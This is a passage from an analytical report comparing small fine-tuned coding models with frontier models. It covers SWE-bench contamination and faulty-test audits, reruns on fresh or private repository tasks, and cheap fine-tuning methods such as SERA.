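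*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 112 passing patches from an agent running GPT-4. It judged 14 incorrect and 11 incomplete, and found that the issue or its discussion already gave the solution for another 37. Excluding all 62 lowers the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.4% to 10.0%. Excluding only the 25 faulty patches lowers it to 17.4%, which is the fairer measure of weak tests because having the solution in the issue makes a task easy but doesn't make its grading wrong.

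### What three frontier models could recite

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests use a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and 4.1 was correct. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark, but either way it had information it wasn't supposed to have for the task.

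OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details the other model should not have been able to give, and it could write the opening words of that model's reply. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the results by hand.

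The published examples differ in how much they prove:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** gave the most convincing one, on the Django username task. From the task ID alone, it produced the gold patch with the correct line numbers, and with the human developer's `^` instead of the `\A` suggested in the issue.
- **GPT-5.2** saw the task ID and part of one sentence, about skipping a database query when the username is missing. It produced the exact new condition, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early, where it would block logins that supply the name under a different field.
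- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the right file and function in the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it. The human fix deleted those lines, so Opus had recited the old code, which any agent working on the task can read anyway.

OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. It published no rates, so the audit doesn't show how many tasks each model can recall or which model recalls the most. The audit also didn't include any small open models.

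### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

Two other studies measured recall by giving models a job with too little information. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the name of a project and the text of an issue. Each model had to name a file that the human fix had changed. Models can sometimes do this from general knowledge of a project, so the researchers also used issues from outside the benchmark. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the models:

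| Source of the issues | o3 | o3-mini | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 68 | 73 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 61 | 71 |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59 | 52 | 56 |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55 | 46 | 56 |

Some issues mention the file that needs fixing, but o3 still did better on SWE-bench Verified than on the other projects (70% against 47%) when the researchers left those issues out. The third row is the most informative because knowing a project's layout should help equally with its old and new issues, yet all three models did 16 or 17 points worse on the newer ones. Part of that difference may arise because OpenAI chose tasks with clear descriptions for SWE-bench Verified, which make the file easier to guess.

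Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and with two months of tasks from SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new ones. The models saw either the issue alone or the issue and a list of the project's files. The table gives Claude 3.5's results, in percent.

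| Source of the issues | Named every changed file, issue only | Named at least one, issue only | Named at least one, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| BeetleBox | 12.2 | 43.0 | 68.6 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4 | 34.9 | 87.2 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 74.0 |

The paper emphasises the first column, where Claude 3.5 did more than five times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. But that column also depends on how many files each fix changes, because naming all of them is harder when there are several. The first two columns are close together on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that most fixes there change a single file. They are far apart on the other sets, so most of those fixes probably change several files. The second column is a fairer comparison, and there Claude 3.5 did 1.7 times as well on SWE-bench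 Verified as on BeetleBox.

When given the file list, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from knowing the projects' file names. This knowledge is evidence of exposure, but it helps little in an actual benchmark run, where every agent can list and search the files.

Remembering the code itself could help models more. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human fix had changed, then asked models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the human version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 13.9% on the other Python projects. For o3-mini, a lighter model than o3, the figures were 3.6% and 2.5%.

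In a further test, models received only the code just before each change and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the human fix exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. The test did not compare these rates with results on fresh code, and a short change can be easy to predict without having seen it. Still, both results suggest that more capable models have memorized more of the code behind the benchmark.

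### SWE-Bench Pro turned out to be faulty too

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI. In the first results from Scale Labs, GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose to 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. In that review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

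Some tests were too strict and some prompts left out requirements, much as in SWE-bench Verified. Other prompts were misleading. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

The fourth fault was tests that check too little. The engineers found it in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review found it in 4.1%. An earlier audit suggests that it is more common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an essay posted the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, reports that lenient tests were the most common fault in 100 random tasks checked with help from Claude. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task's tests pass only if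 the "is not one of" operator gives the wrong answer.

The two audits may disagree because they selected tasks differently. The essay's sample was random, while OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are good for finding strict tests but poor for finding lenient ones.

### OpenAI's interest and the benchmark authors' replies

OpenAI's February decision to drop one of these benchmarks doesn't look self-serving, though it deserves some suspicion because the company sells models that compete on them. *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Latent Space's interview with two of the OpenAI staff involved, points out that the company was recommending a benchmark on which Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models.

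The July decision to drop SWE-Bench Pro was more convenient for OpenAI. In April, Anthropic had reported a score of 77.8% on the benchmark for Mythos Preview, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the withdrawal coincided with the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also seen that dropping the benchmark could improve its ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at 73.

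However, outside evidence supports the finding itself. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, defended SWE-bench Verified in the Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's decision, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. He agreed that the benchmark was saturated at Mythos Preview's 93.9%, but said any model below that score still had room to improve. That includes most small open models. But OpenAI believes further gains partly measure how well a model guesses function names, and Press didn't address this in his reply.

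Press (2026) later answered the charge that models had memorised the answers by pointing out that scores on SWE-bench started near zero. This is a good argument for the first models. Aleithan and colleagues found that 94% of the issues predated the training cutoffs of the models they considered, yet early models solved very few of them, so having the projects in the training data was clearly not enough. But the argument hardly applies to models trained years later, after copies of the tasks and solutions had spread, and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce at least one patch in full.

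### Which way do these errors push the gap?

Tasks that no model can pass make two models look closer than they are. Suppose all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, and a frontier model solved 98% of the other 418 while a small model solved 90%. Their scores on the full benchmark would be 81.9% and 75.2%, so an 8-point gap would shrink to 6.7. The small model would fail five times as often as the frontier model on the sound tasks, but only 1.4 times as often on the full benchmark.

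Both models fail impossible tasks, so those tasks can't put the weaker model ahead. But a narrow test can favor the weaker model if that model happens to choose the name the test expects and the stronger one doesn't.

Recall can outweigh this compression. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points. If the frontier model in the example passed that many faulty tasks from memory and the small model passed none, they would score 88.1% and 75.2%, a gap of almost 13 points, compared with a real difference of 8 on sound tasks.

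Anthropic's system card has the most direct evidence of how much memorisation adds to a lead. A Claude model compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised it, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would share. A second check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then rescored its models, excluding every task on which either check had flagged any model. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro.

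Removing the flagged tasks narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified the full lead was 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Anthropic found that putting the flagged tasks back lowered the older models' pass rates but not Mythos Preview's, and said this fits with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones. The true effect of memorisation could be larger, because Anthropic was checking its own product with its own model, and the method can miss a model that remembers a required name but writes the rest of the code itself.

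Together with Liang and colleagues' results, this suggests that recall on SWE-bench favours the stronger model, which would exaggerate a frontier model's lead over a small one. But none of these researchers tested a small fine-tuned model alongside the frontier model it was supposed to match. Open models can also benefit from recall. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite a study that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in StarCoder's training data, and fine-tuning on GitHub issues may add more. The effect of lenient tests on the comparison is also unknown, because METR doesn't say in its summary whether weaker models' passing patches are worse.

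OpenAI could settle part of this by naming the 82 faulty tasks. Anyone could then use the public task-by-task results to rescore small and frontier models on the remaining 418. But OpenAI published its findings for both benchmarks without the labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

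## Do the scores hold when others rerun them on new problems?

Memorised answers and outdated baselines matter less when an outsider runs both models on problems that neither has seen. Evaluators can collect problems published after the models were trained, write new ones, use private code, or change the requirements of familiar problems. The new problems usually differ in difficulty from the old ones, so a lower score does not prove that the earlier one was inflated, and the gap between the two models is more informative.

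### Competition problems with dates

LiveCodeBench, from 2024, takes its problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records each problem's publication date. Evaluators can then limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. Colegrove's 2023 rerun used recent LeetCode problems for the same reason.

Researchers can also use the dates to track a model's score from month to month. A sudden fall near the end of the model's training period suggests that its training data included the earlier problems. The LiveCodeBench team found such a fall in DeepSeek's open code models, which did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards. Most other models' scores didn't fall this way, so harder problems probably don't explain it.

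The team also compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Closed models and base models tended to do about equally well on both. Another group, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well on HumanEval+ but poorly on the newer problems. The researchers suggested that these models had overfitted to HumanEval, perhaps because their fine-tuning data wasn't varied enough.

A model tuned on thousands of short functions could also struggle with contest problems even if no test problems had leaked into its training data, because contest problems have longer descriptions than HumanEval's and often require a whole program. Either way, its HumanEval score overstates how well it programs in general.

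Testing models on problems published after their training data ends has limits, because developers don't always say when that data ends, and a new contest problem may need the same algorithm as an old one.

### SWE-rebench in early 2026

SWE-rebench (2026) applies the same idea to repository tasks. It regularly adds tasks from recent changes to GitHub projects, runs most models in its own harness and gives each model five attempts per task. It marks a result in red if any of the tasks are older than the model.

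The January 2026 round had 48 tasks, according to AI-Radar, and the February round had 57. These are the results, in percent, for two open models and the frontier model Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | January pass@1 | January pass@5 | February pass@1 | February pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (80B, 3B active) | 40.0 | 64.6 | 54.4 | 63.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (large, 229B) | 39.6 | – | 54.6 | 63.2 |
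| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 65.3 | 70.2 |

In January, Qwen3-Coder-Next trailed Opus 4.6 by almost 12 points on pass@1 but led it by 6 on pass@5. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Tops SWE-rebench at Pass@5 With Only 3B Active Parameters* argues that pass@5 matters more for coding agents because tools such as Cursor and Claude Code retry automatically. But those tools don't have the benchmark's hidden tests to check which attempt worked.

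Qwen3-Coder-Next's pass@5 lead in January was also small, at 31 tasks to 28. In February, Opus 4.6 led by 40 tasks to 36. The pass@1 gap barely changed, from 11.7 points in January to 10.9 in February.

Opus 4.6 gains little from retries because it tends to solve the same tasks every time. In February, it solved 34 tasks in all five attempts and only six others at least once. Devstral-Small-2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, gains much more from retries. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 26 points on pass@1 but by only 7 on pass@5.

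All three models in the table scored 14 or 15 points higher in February. The tasks were new, and SWE-rebench had also changed its rules. It removed an 80-step limit, dropped a worked demonstration from the prompt, and began supplying the names of functions that the tests call for some tasks. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Qwen3-Coder-Next gained hardly any ground on Opus 4.6, even though it averaged 154 turns per problem in February and so seemed likely to benefit most from the end of the step limit.

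Those long sessions also made the small model more expensive to run. Qwen3-Coder-Next used about 8.1 million tokens per problem, compared with 1.3 million for Opus 4.6, and SWE-rebench estimates the cost per problem at $1.67, compared with $1.12 for Opus 4.6. Five attempts with Qwen3-Coder-Next would cost more than seven times as much as one with Opus 4.6.

Another small model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better. It solved 58.9% of the February tasks on the first attempt, about one task fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60.7%) and about four fewer than Opus 4.6. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (58.2%) and cost about half as much per problem as either Claude model.

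The leaderboard's error margins understate the uncertainty in its rankings. SWE-rebench gives Opus 4.6 an error margin of 0.66 points, which can only reflect variation between runs. The selection of the 57 tasks adds a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap of one to four tasks is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### One claim, rerun on old and new tasks

MiniMax M2.5 is not small, but outsiders have tested its claimed performance on both the old tasks and new ones. Aigazine puts its claimed score on SWE-bench Verified at about 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. The site contrasts this with the model's much lower SWE-rebench score and calls the gap between marketing and reality "stark".

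That contrast is misleading because Opus 4.6's score fell too. From the claimed score to the January round, MiniMax M2.5 lost 40.6 points and Opus 4.6 lost 29.1. Most of MiniMax M2.5's drop therefore comes from moving to a harder test with a different setup, and only the extra 11.5 points still need explaining.

The harness doesn't seem to explain it. In February 2026, the SWE-bench maintainers ran many models on SWE-bench Verified with the same prompt and the same minimal harness. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists MiniMax M2.5 at 75.8% and Opus 4.6 at 75.6%, a difference of one task out of 500. Both scored 4 to 5 points below their claimed results, so the claimed tie held up on the old tasks.

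MiniMax M2.5 trailed on new tasks, by 12.1 points in January and 10.7 in February. Finding nearly the same gap on two separate sets of tasks makes chance a less likely explanation. The January tasks were slightly older than the model, which came out in mid-February, but any training on them would have helped its score.

One explanation is that MiniMax M2.5 had benefited more than Opus 4.6 from training on SWE-bench or similar tasks. Another is that harder tasks separate models that look equal on easier ones. The evaluation company Vals AI breaks down SWE-bench Verified scores by how long a task takes, which allows a rough check on whether difficulty explains the gap. On the 42 tasks that take one to four hours, MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% and Opus 4.6 solved 43%, a difference of about two tasks. The gap is therefore only slightly wider on the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This makes the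 training explanation more plausible, but 42 tasks are too few to settle the question.

### One harness for every model

Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard covers 88 combinations of model and harness, nearly all of them run in mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI stopped adding models in September 2026 because the scores had saturated. The table lists open models by size class, smallest first, then three Claude models. The first three columns of results are percentages, and the last is the cost per task.

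| Model | All 500 tasks | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.0 | 68 | 33 | $0.91 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 86.0 | 86 | 69 | $1.08 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (large) | 74.2 | 71 | 38 | $0.46 |
| GLM 5.2 (large) | 82.8 | 82 | 67 | $0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (large) | 96.4 | 95 | 100 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 75 | 43 | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 88 | 74 | $1.92 |
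| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 97 | 90 | $1.29 |

Qwen 3.8 27B beat Opus 4.6 by almost 8 points under the same conditions and came within 3 points of Opus 4.8. A developer could accurately say that a 27-billion-parameter model had overtaken a model that was at the frontier in February. But Qwen was 11 points behind Opus 5 overall and 21 points behind on the longer tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, was three tasks behind Opus 5, which is effectively a tie.

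Despite its small size, Qwen 3.8 27B cost only 16% less per task than Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced closed model, scored 93.0% at $0.04 per task.

Using the same harness removes one source of unfairness, but both models may still have memorized the tasks. OpenAI judged 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks seriously faulty. Qwen 3.8 27B passed 430 tasks and Opus 5 passed 485, so they must have passed at least 12 and 67 of the faulty ones, respectively, by guessing or from memory. High scores on this benchmark are therefore poor evidence of either model's skill.

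Results can differ even with the same harness. Liu and Han measured 79.3% for Qwen 3.8 27B in mini-SWE-agent on 445 of the tasks. If the model had also solved the other 55 tasks, its total would have been 81.6%, still more than 4 points below the figure from Vals AI. The smaller task set cannot explain the whole difference, so settings, software versions or variation between runs must have contributed.

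### DeepSWE, with tasks written from scratch

Datacurve built DeepSWE without using old GitHub issues. In its 113 tasks, models add new features to 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no merged fix exists for a model to remember or look up. Each task has a hand-written program that checks what the finished code does and accepts different ways of writing it.

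For the public leaderboard, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent without internet access and attempts each task four times. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, but a fault at the company hosting the model does not.

DeepSWE separated models that had looked almost equal. This table compares the same models' early DeepSWE and Vals AI results, in percent. Both used mini-SWE-agent, though not always with the same reasoning effort.

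| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 (large, open) | 75.0 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 (large, open) | 76.2 | 24 |
| GLM 5.1 (large, open) | 76.4 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6 | 67 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the six models scored within 8 points of each other. On DeepSWE's new tasks, GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as any of the others. The models far behind it included two closed models as well as the three open ones, and one of the closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored below all three open models.

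An outside rerun supports the low result for MiniMax-M3. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* (2026) reports that the model solved 15 of 113 tasks (13.3%) in the unmodified harness, with one attempt per task. With an extended cap, it solved 19 (16.8%). The leaderboard score is 20%, plus or minus 4 points, so 16.8% is within the margin and 13.3% is somewhat below it.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Cognition's SWE-2 Flash, with 12 billion active parameters, reached 60.1% on DeepSWE 1.1. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* (2026) tracked 32 models by November, with scores from 42.2% to 79.0%. Meta reported the highest score, for its own model, Muse Wonder.

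DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, but outsiders could run them by early June 2026, so models trained after that may have had them in their training data. A score of 75% in November is therefore not quite comparable to a score of 67% from the first weeks.

### Familiar tasks with changed requirements

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests for this kind of practice. Its creators took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, altered what each one asks for or the code it starts from, and revised the tests and reference solutions accordingly. One change, for example, requires lowercase filenames. A model may fail if it repeats a particular solution it has learned instead of adapting to the changed task.

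*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two open models in one local harness, using four attempts per original task and two per altered task.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8 | 62.5 | 13.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (large, 2.8T) | 83.8 | 68.0 | 15.8 |

The drops amount to about 12 and 14 tasks. The researchers conclude that the models may have overfitted to DeepSWE, but the altered tasks could also be harder. If each change added one requirement that any good agent meets 82% of the time, the scores would fall to 62.2% and 68.7%, almost exactly what the researchers measured. Both models lost nearly the same share of their scores, which could happen if the tasks had become harder for everyone or if both models had overfitted to the same degree.

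Testing a model released before DeepSWE could help separate the explanations. It can't have been trained on the original tasks, so its drop in score would show how much harder the changes made them. Only a larger drop in a newer model would point to overfitting. Evaluators could also read the failed attempts. An agent that reads the new requirement but writes code for the old one is probably relying on memory, while an agent that tries to meet the new requirement and makes a mistake has just found the task difficult.

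Kimi K3.1 Pro tended to follow an old Terminal-Bench rule in an edited task, which makes overfitting more plausible for it than for DeepSeek's model, but that evidence comes from a different benchmark. The rerun also included no closed frontier models, so it can't show whether open models overfit more than closed ones.

The same ambiguity affects new versions of a benchmark. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the tasks in its earlier benchmark with larger ones, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and graded them more strictly. Cognition's own large model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, so the gap between them grew from about 5 points to almost 22.

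Meta's Muse Wonder fell from 47.0% to 24.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%, though neither company makes FrontierCode. Cognition makes both the benchmark and SWE-2, so SWE-2 might have fitted the older tasks too closely, but that wouldn't explain the other two models' drops. Larger tasks seem to favour the two strongest models over all the others. Cognition notes "significant room for improvement" for open models, an unfavourable finding for its own product.

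### Tests on private code

Testing models on a company's private code protects against training-data contamination better than using a new public benchmark, because the tasks stay out of other developers' training data. It also directly shows that company, at least, which model works better on its code. However, outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the test.

The clearest result in favour of an open model comes from the software company Databricks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues built tasks from recent changes by the company's engineers that were not fully AI-generated. They rewrote each task description to state the goal without giving away the solution, held back the tests, and checked every task by hand. They also rewrote tests that accepted only one way of writing the code.

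On private code, GLM 5.2, a large open model, was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus 4.8. GLM 5.2 had trailed by almost 6 points on SWE-bench Verified in the Vals AI runs, so its relative performance improved on private code, whereas MiniMax M2.5's worsened on SWE-rebench. If Opus 4.8 has memorized more of SWE-bench's public fixes than GLM 5.2 has, that would explain GLM 5.2's improvement.

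There could also be a real difference between the tied models. Opus 4.8 solved 87% of the tasks, and at that level an unpaired test with one run per model needs about 240 tasks for a 6-point gap to be significant. Databricks also sells software that routes requests among models, so it benefits when customers use a cheaper model for some of their work. Still, Gaba and colleagues had a direct interest in choosing well for their own engineers, and they graded by running tests instead of using a language model as the judge.

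Private tasks can have the same Git history leak as SWE-bench. A few early Databricks results looked too good, and the run records showed that the correct code was still in the history. The researchers then cut each working copy off from the repository.

A second private test gives less favourable results. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed code from several businesses and wrote brief instructions for ten tasks. In one task, the agent must repair a billing system so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. The repair involves two tax services and a ledger. Each model attempted every task eight times, usually in its maker's own harness.

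| Model | Harness | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 (large, open) | Claude Code | 28.8 |
| Kimi K3 (large, open) | Kimi Code | 18.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.2 |

GLM 5.3 scored 10 points below Claude Fable 5.1 and more than 10 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been less than a point apart. The new test had only ten tasks, so the standard error of each score could be as high as 15 points. The results show that current models fail most of this work, but they are too imprecise to rank the models.

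Neither company reported on a model as small as Qwen 3.8 27B, so the best evidence for small models on fresh repository tasks is still Qwen3.5-27B's SWE-rebench result, which was close to Sonnet 4.6's on public code.

### Claimed and rerun scores

The table lists these reruns with the earlier ones from 2023 and from the repaired test environments, smaller models first. All scores are percentages, and pass@1 unless otherwise noted. For GLM 5.2 and SWE-2, the first score comes from an evaluator's or developer's benchmark run, not from a claim to have beaten a frontier model.

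| Model | Claimed or first score | Rerun score | Frontier model, before and after | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-34B | 73.2 | 69.5 | GPT-4: 67.0, then 84.1 | One person ran both models on HumanEval, with a later version of GPT-4 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 (40B) | 81.4 | 76.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 77.2, no rerun | The developer removed later commits from the environment |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (80B, 3B active), pass@5 | 64.6 | 63.2 | Claude Opus 4.6: 58.3, then 70.2 | New tasks a month later, and looser limits |
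| MiniMax M2.5 (large) | 80.2 | 75.8 | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.8, then 75.6 | Same tasks, one harness for both |
| MiniMax M2.5 (large) | 80.2 | 39.6 | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.8, then 51.7 | New tasks from January 2026 and a different harness |
| Composer 2.5 (large) | 79.2 | 71.6 | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.3, then 76.1 | Same tasks, without old history or open internet access |
| GLM 5.2 (large) | 82.8 | Tied with Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8: 88.6, then 87 | Private Databricks code |
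| SWE-2 (large) | 50.0 | 23.9 | Claude Opus 5.5: 54.6, then 45.5 | New, larger tasks and stricter grading |

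## When can a small fine-tuned model really match a larger one?

Most open models in these reruns are general coding models. A small model has a better chance of matching a frontier model if its developers tune it for one narrow job. But when a headline reports a match, it is rarely clear whether the two models score equally on one benchmark, do equally well at one kind of task, or are equally good at programming in general.

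A small fine-tuned model can match a larger one on a benchmark without matching it on other coding tasks. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) introduces TraceEval, which tests whether models can work out from a program's code which of its functions call which others. The researchers tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 8,454 programs from the benchmark's own training set. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 71.2, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 72.9. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 65.1, ahead of GPT-5.4's 60.0, but this doesn't show that it is better at programming in general. The frontier models were given none of the training examples, and the researchers attribute the small models' gains mainly to learning how the benchmark labels its answers. They also reported the best saved version of each tuned model, which may have inflated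 the small models' scores slightly.

### Why specialisation can work

A small fine-tuned model can match a larger one on a narrow task, because the task requires only part of what a general model knows, and the general model may know little about it. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 4,633 checked examples of FORM, a language for the long algebraic calculations of particle physics. It beat a 756-billion-parameter model by more than 20 points, even though the larger model had 6,000 characters of syntax documentation in its prompt. The researchers say the larger model had never seen FORM code in pre-training. They tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, partly because of cost, so the study doesn't show how the small model compares with frontier models.

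Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use knowledge it already has. In *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026), tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a security review task from 4.8% to 96.6%. The untuned model had rarely given its verdict in the required format. When the researchers read its 355 answers more leniently, they found a verdict in 150, of which 148 were correct, so lenient reading alone would have raised its score to about 42%.

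Coding agents have similar problems with tool commands. Dettmers (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model solved almost no SWE-bench tasks, largely because it miscopied function names. Matching each wrong name to the nearest real function raised its score to 7%, and closing unfinished tool commands raised it to 14%. After more such repairs, it reached 24%, close to GPT-4o's 25% at the time. Dettmers made these repairs outside the model, but a small model can learn to avoid the errors by imitating a stronger model's sessions.

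Training on source code alone is less useful. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tuned two small models on the source code of software libraries and found that this was not an effective way to teach them to use those libraries. A model also needs examples of someone working with the code.

Reinforcement learning against tests rewards a model for passing them, which is exactly what the benchmark measures. The small model doesn't rely on a stronger model's examples, so it can surpass any available teacher model. But if it fails nearly every task at first, it has few successes to learn from. This training also doesn't encourage qualities that the tests don't check, such as readable code.

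### How SERA learns from a larger model

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released its SERA coding models in January 2026. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, describe a cheap way to generate training sessions from any codebase, even one without tests. A larger open model, GLM-4.5-Air or GLM-4.6, acts as the teacher:

1. A program picks a function from working code and tells the teacher that there is a bug related to it. The type of bug comes from a list of 51, and nobody has actually planted one.
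2. The teacher explores the code and changes something. Often it tidies the code or adds a missing check instead of fixing a bug.
3. The teacher writes a description of its change, following the format of an example from SWE-bench Verified.
4. The teacher starts again with only that description and tries to reproduce the change.
5. A program calculates what share of the changed lines in the first patch also appear in the second. The researchers can then discard sessions below a chosen threshold, such as 50%.

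They call this soft verification because it compares the two patches without running any tests. With up to 7,400 sessions, models scored about the same whether the filter's threshold was zero or a perfect match. The main model, SERA-32B, was trained on about 25,000 second-round sessions with no threshold. Removing the teacher's written reasoning lowered the score much more, from 41% to 23%. The researchers suspect that the small model mainly learns how to search a codebase and turn a request into an edit, which even a session with a wrong answer can teach. Correct examples may matter more once a model has mastered those skills.

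SERA-32B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, which scored 24.4% on SWE-bench Verified. SERA-32B scored 49.5%, averaged over three runs with each session limited to about 32,000 tokens. Its teacher, GLM-4.6, scored 60.8%. In reply to a complaint that the announcement ignored Meta's CWM, Shen wrote that the team made only one attempt per task.

At this session length, SERA-32B tied with the slightly smaller Devstral-Small-2, which scored 50.0%. But Devstral-Small-2 gained more from longer sessions. It led by 59.1% to 54.2% with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and scored 68.0% with 256,000. The tie therefore matters mainly to users whose hardware can't handle longer sessions.

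The researchers estimate that beating earlier models with fully public code and data costs about $2,000, or 40 days on one graphics processor. They also estimate that their method is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning. Another team spent $9,202 on reinforcement learning to reach 39.4%, and SERA would reach the same score for $352, according to its fitted cost curve. However, the other team had no teacher to imitate, and SERA's figure excludes the cost of developing one. Estimates for higher scores are much less certain. The estimated cost of matching Devstral-Small-2, with GLM-4.5-Air as a paid teacher, is about $7,000 in one appendix and $23,000 in another.

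### Tuning a model to one codebase

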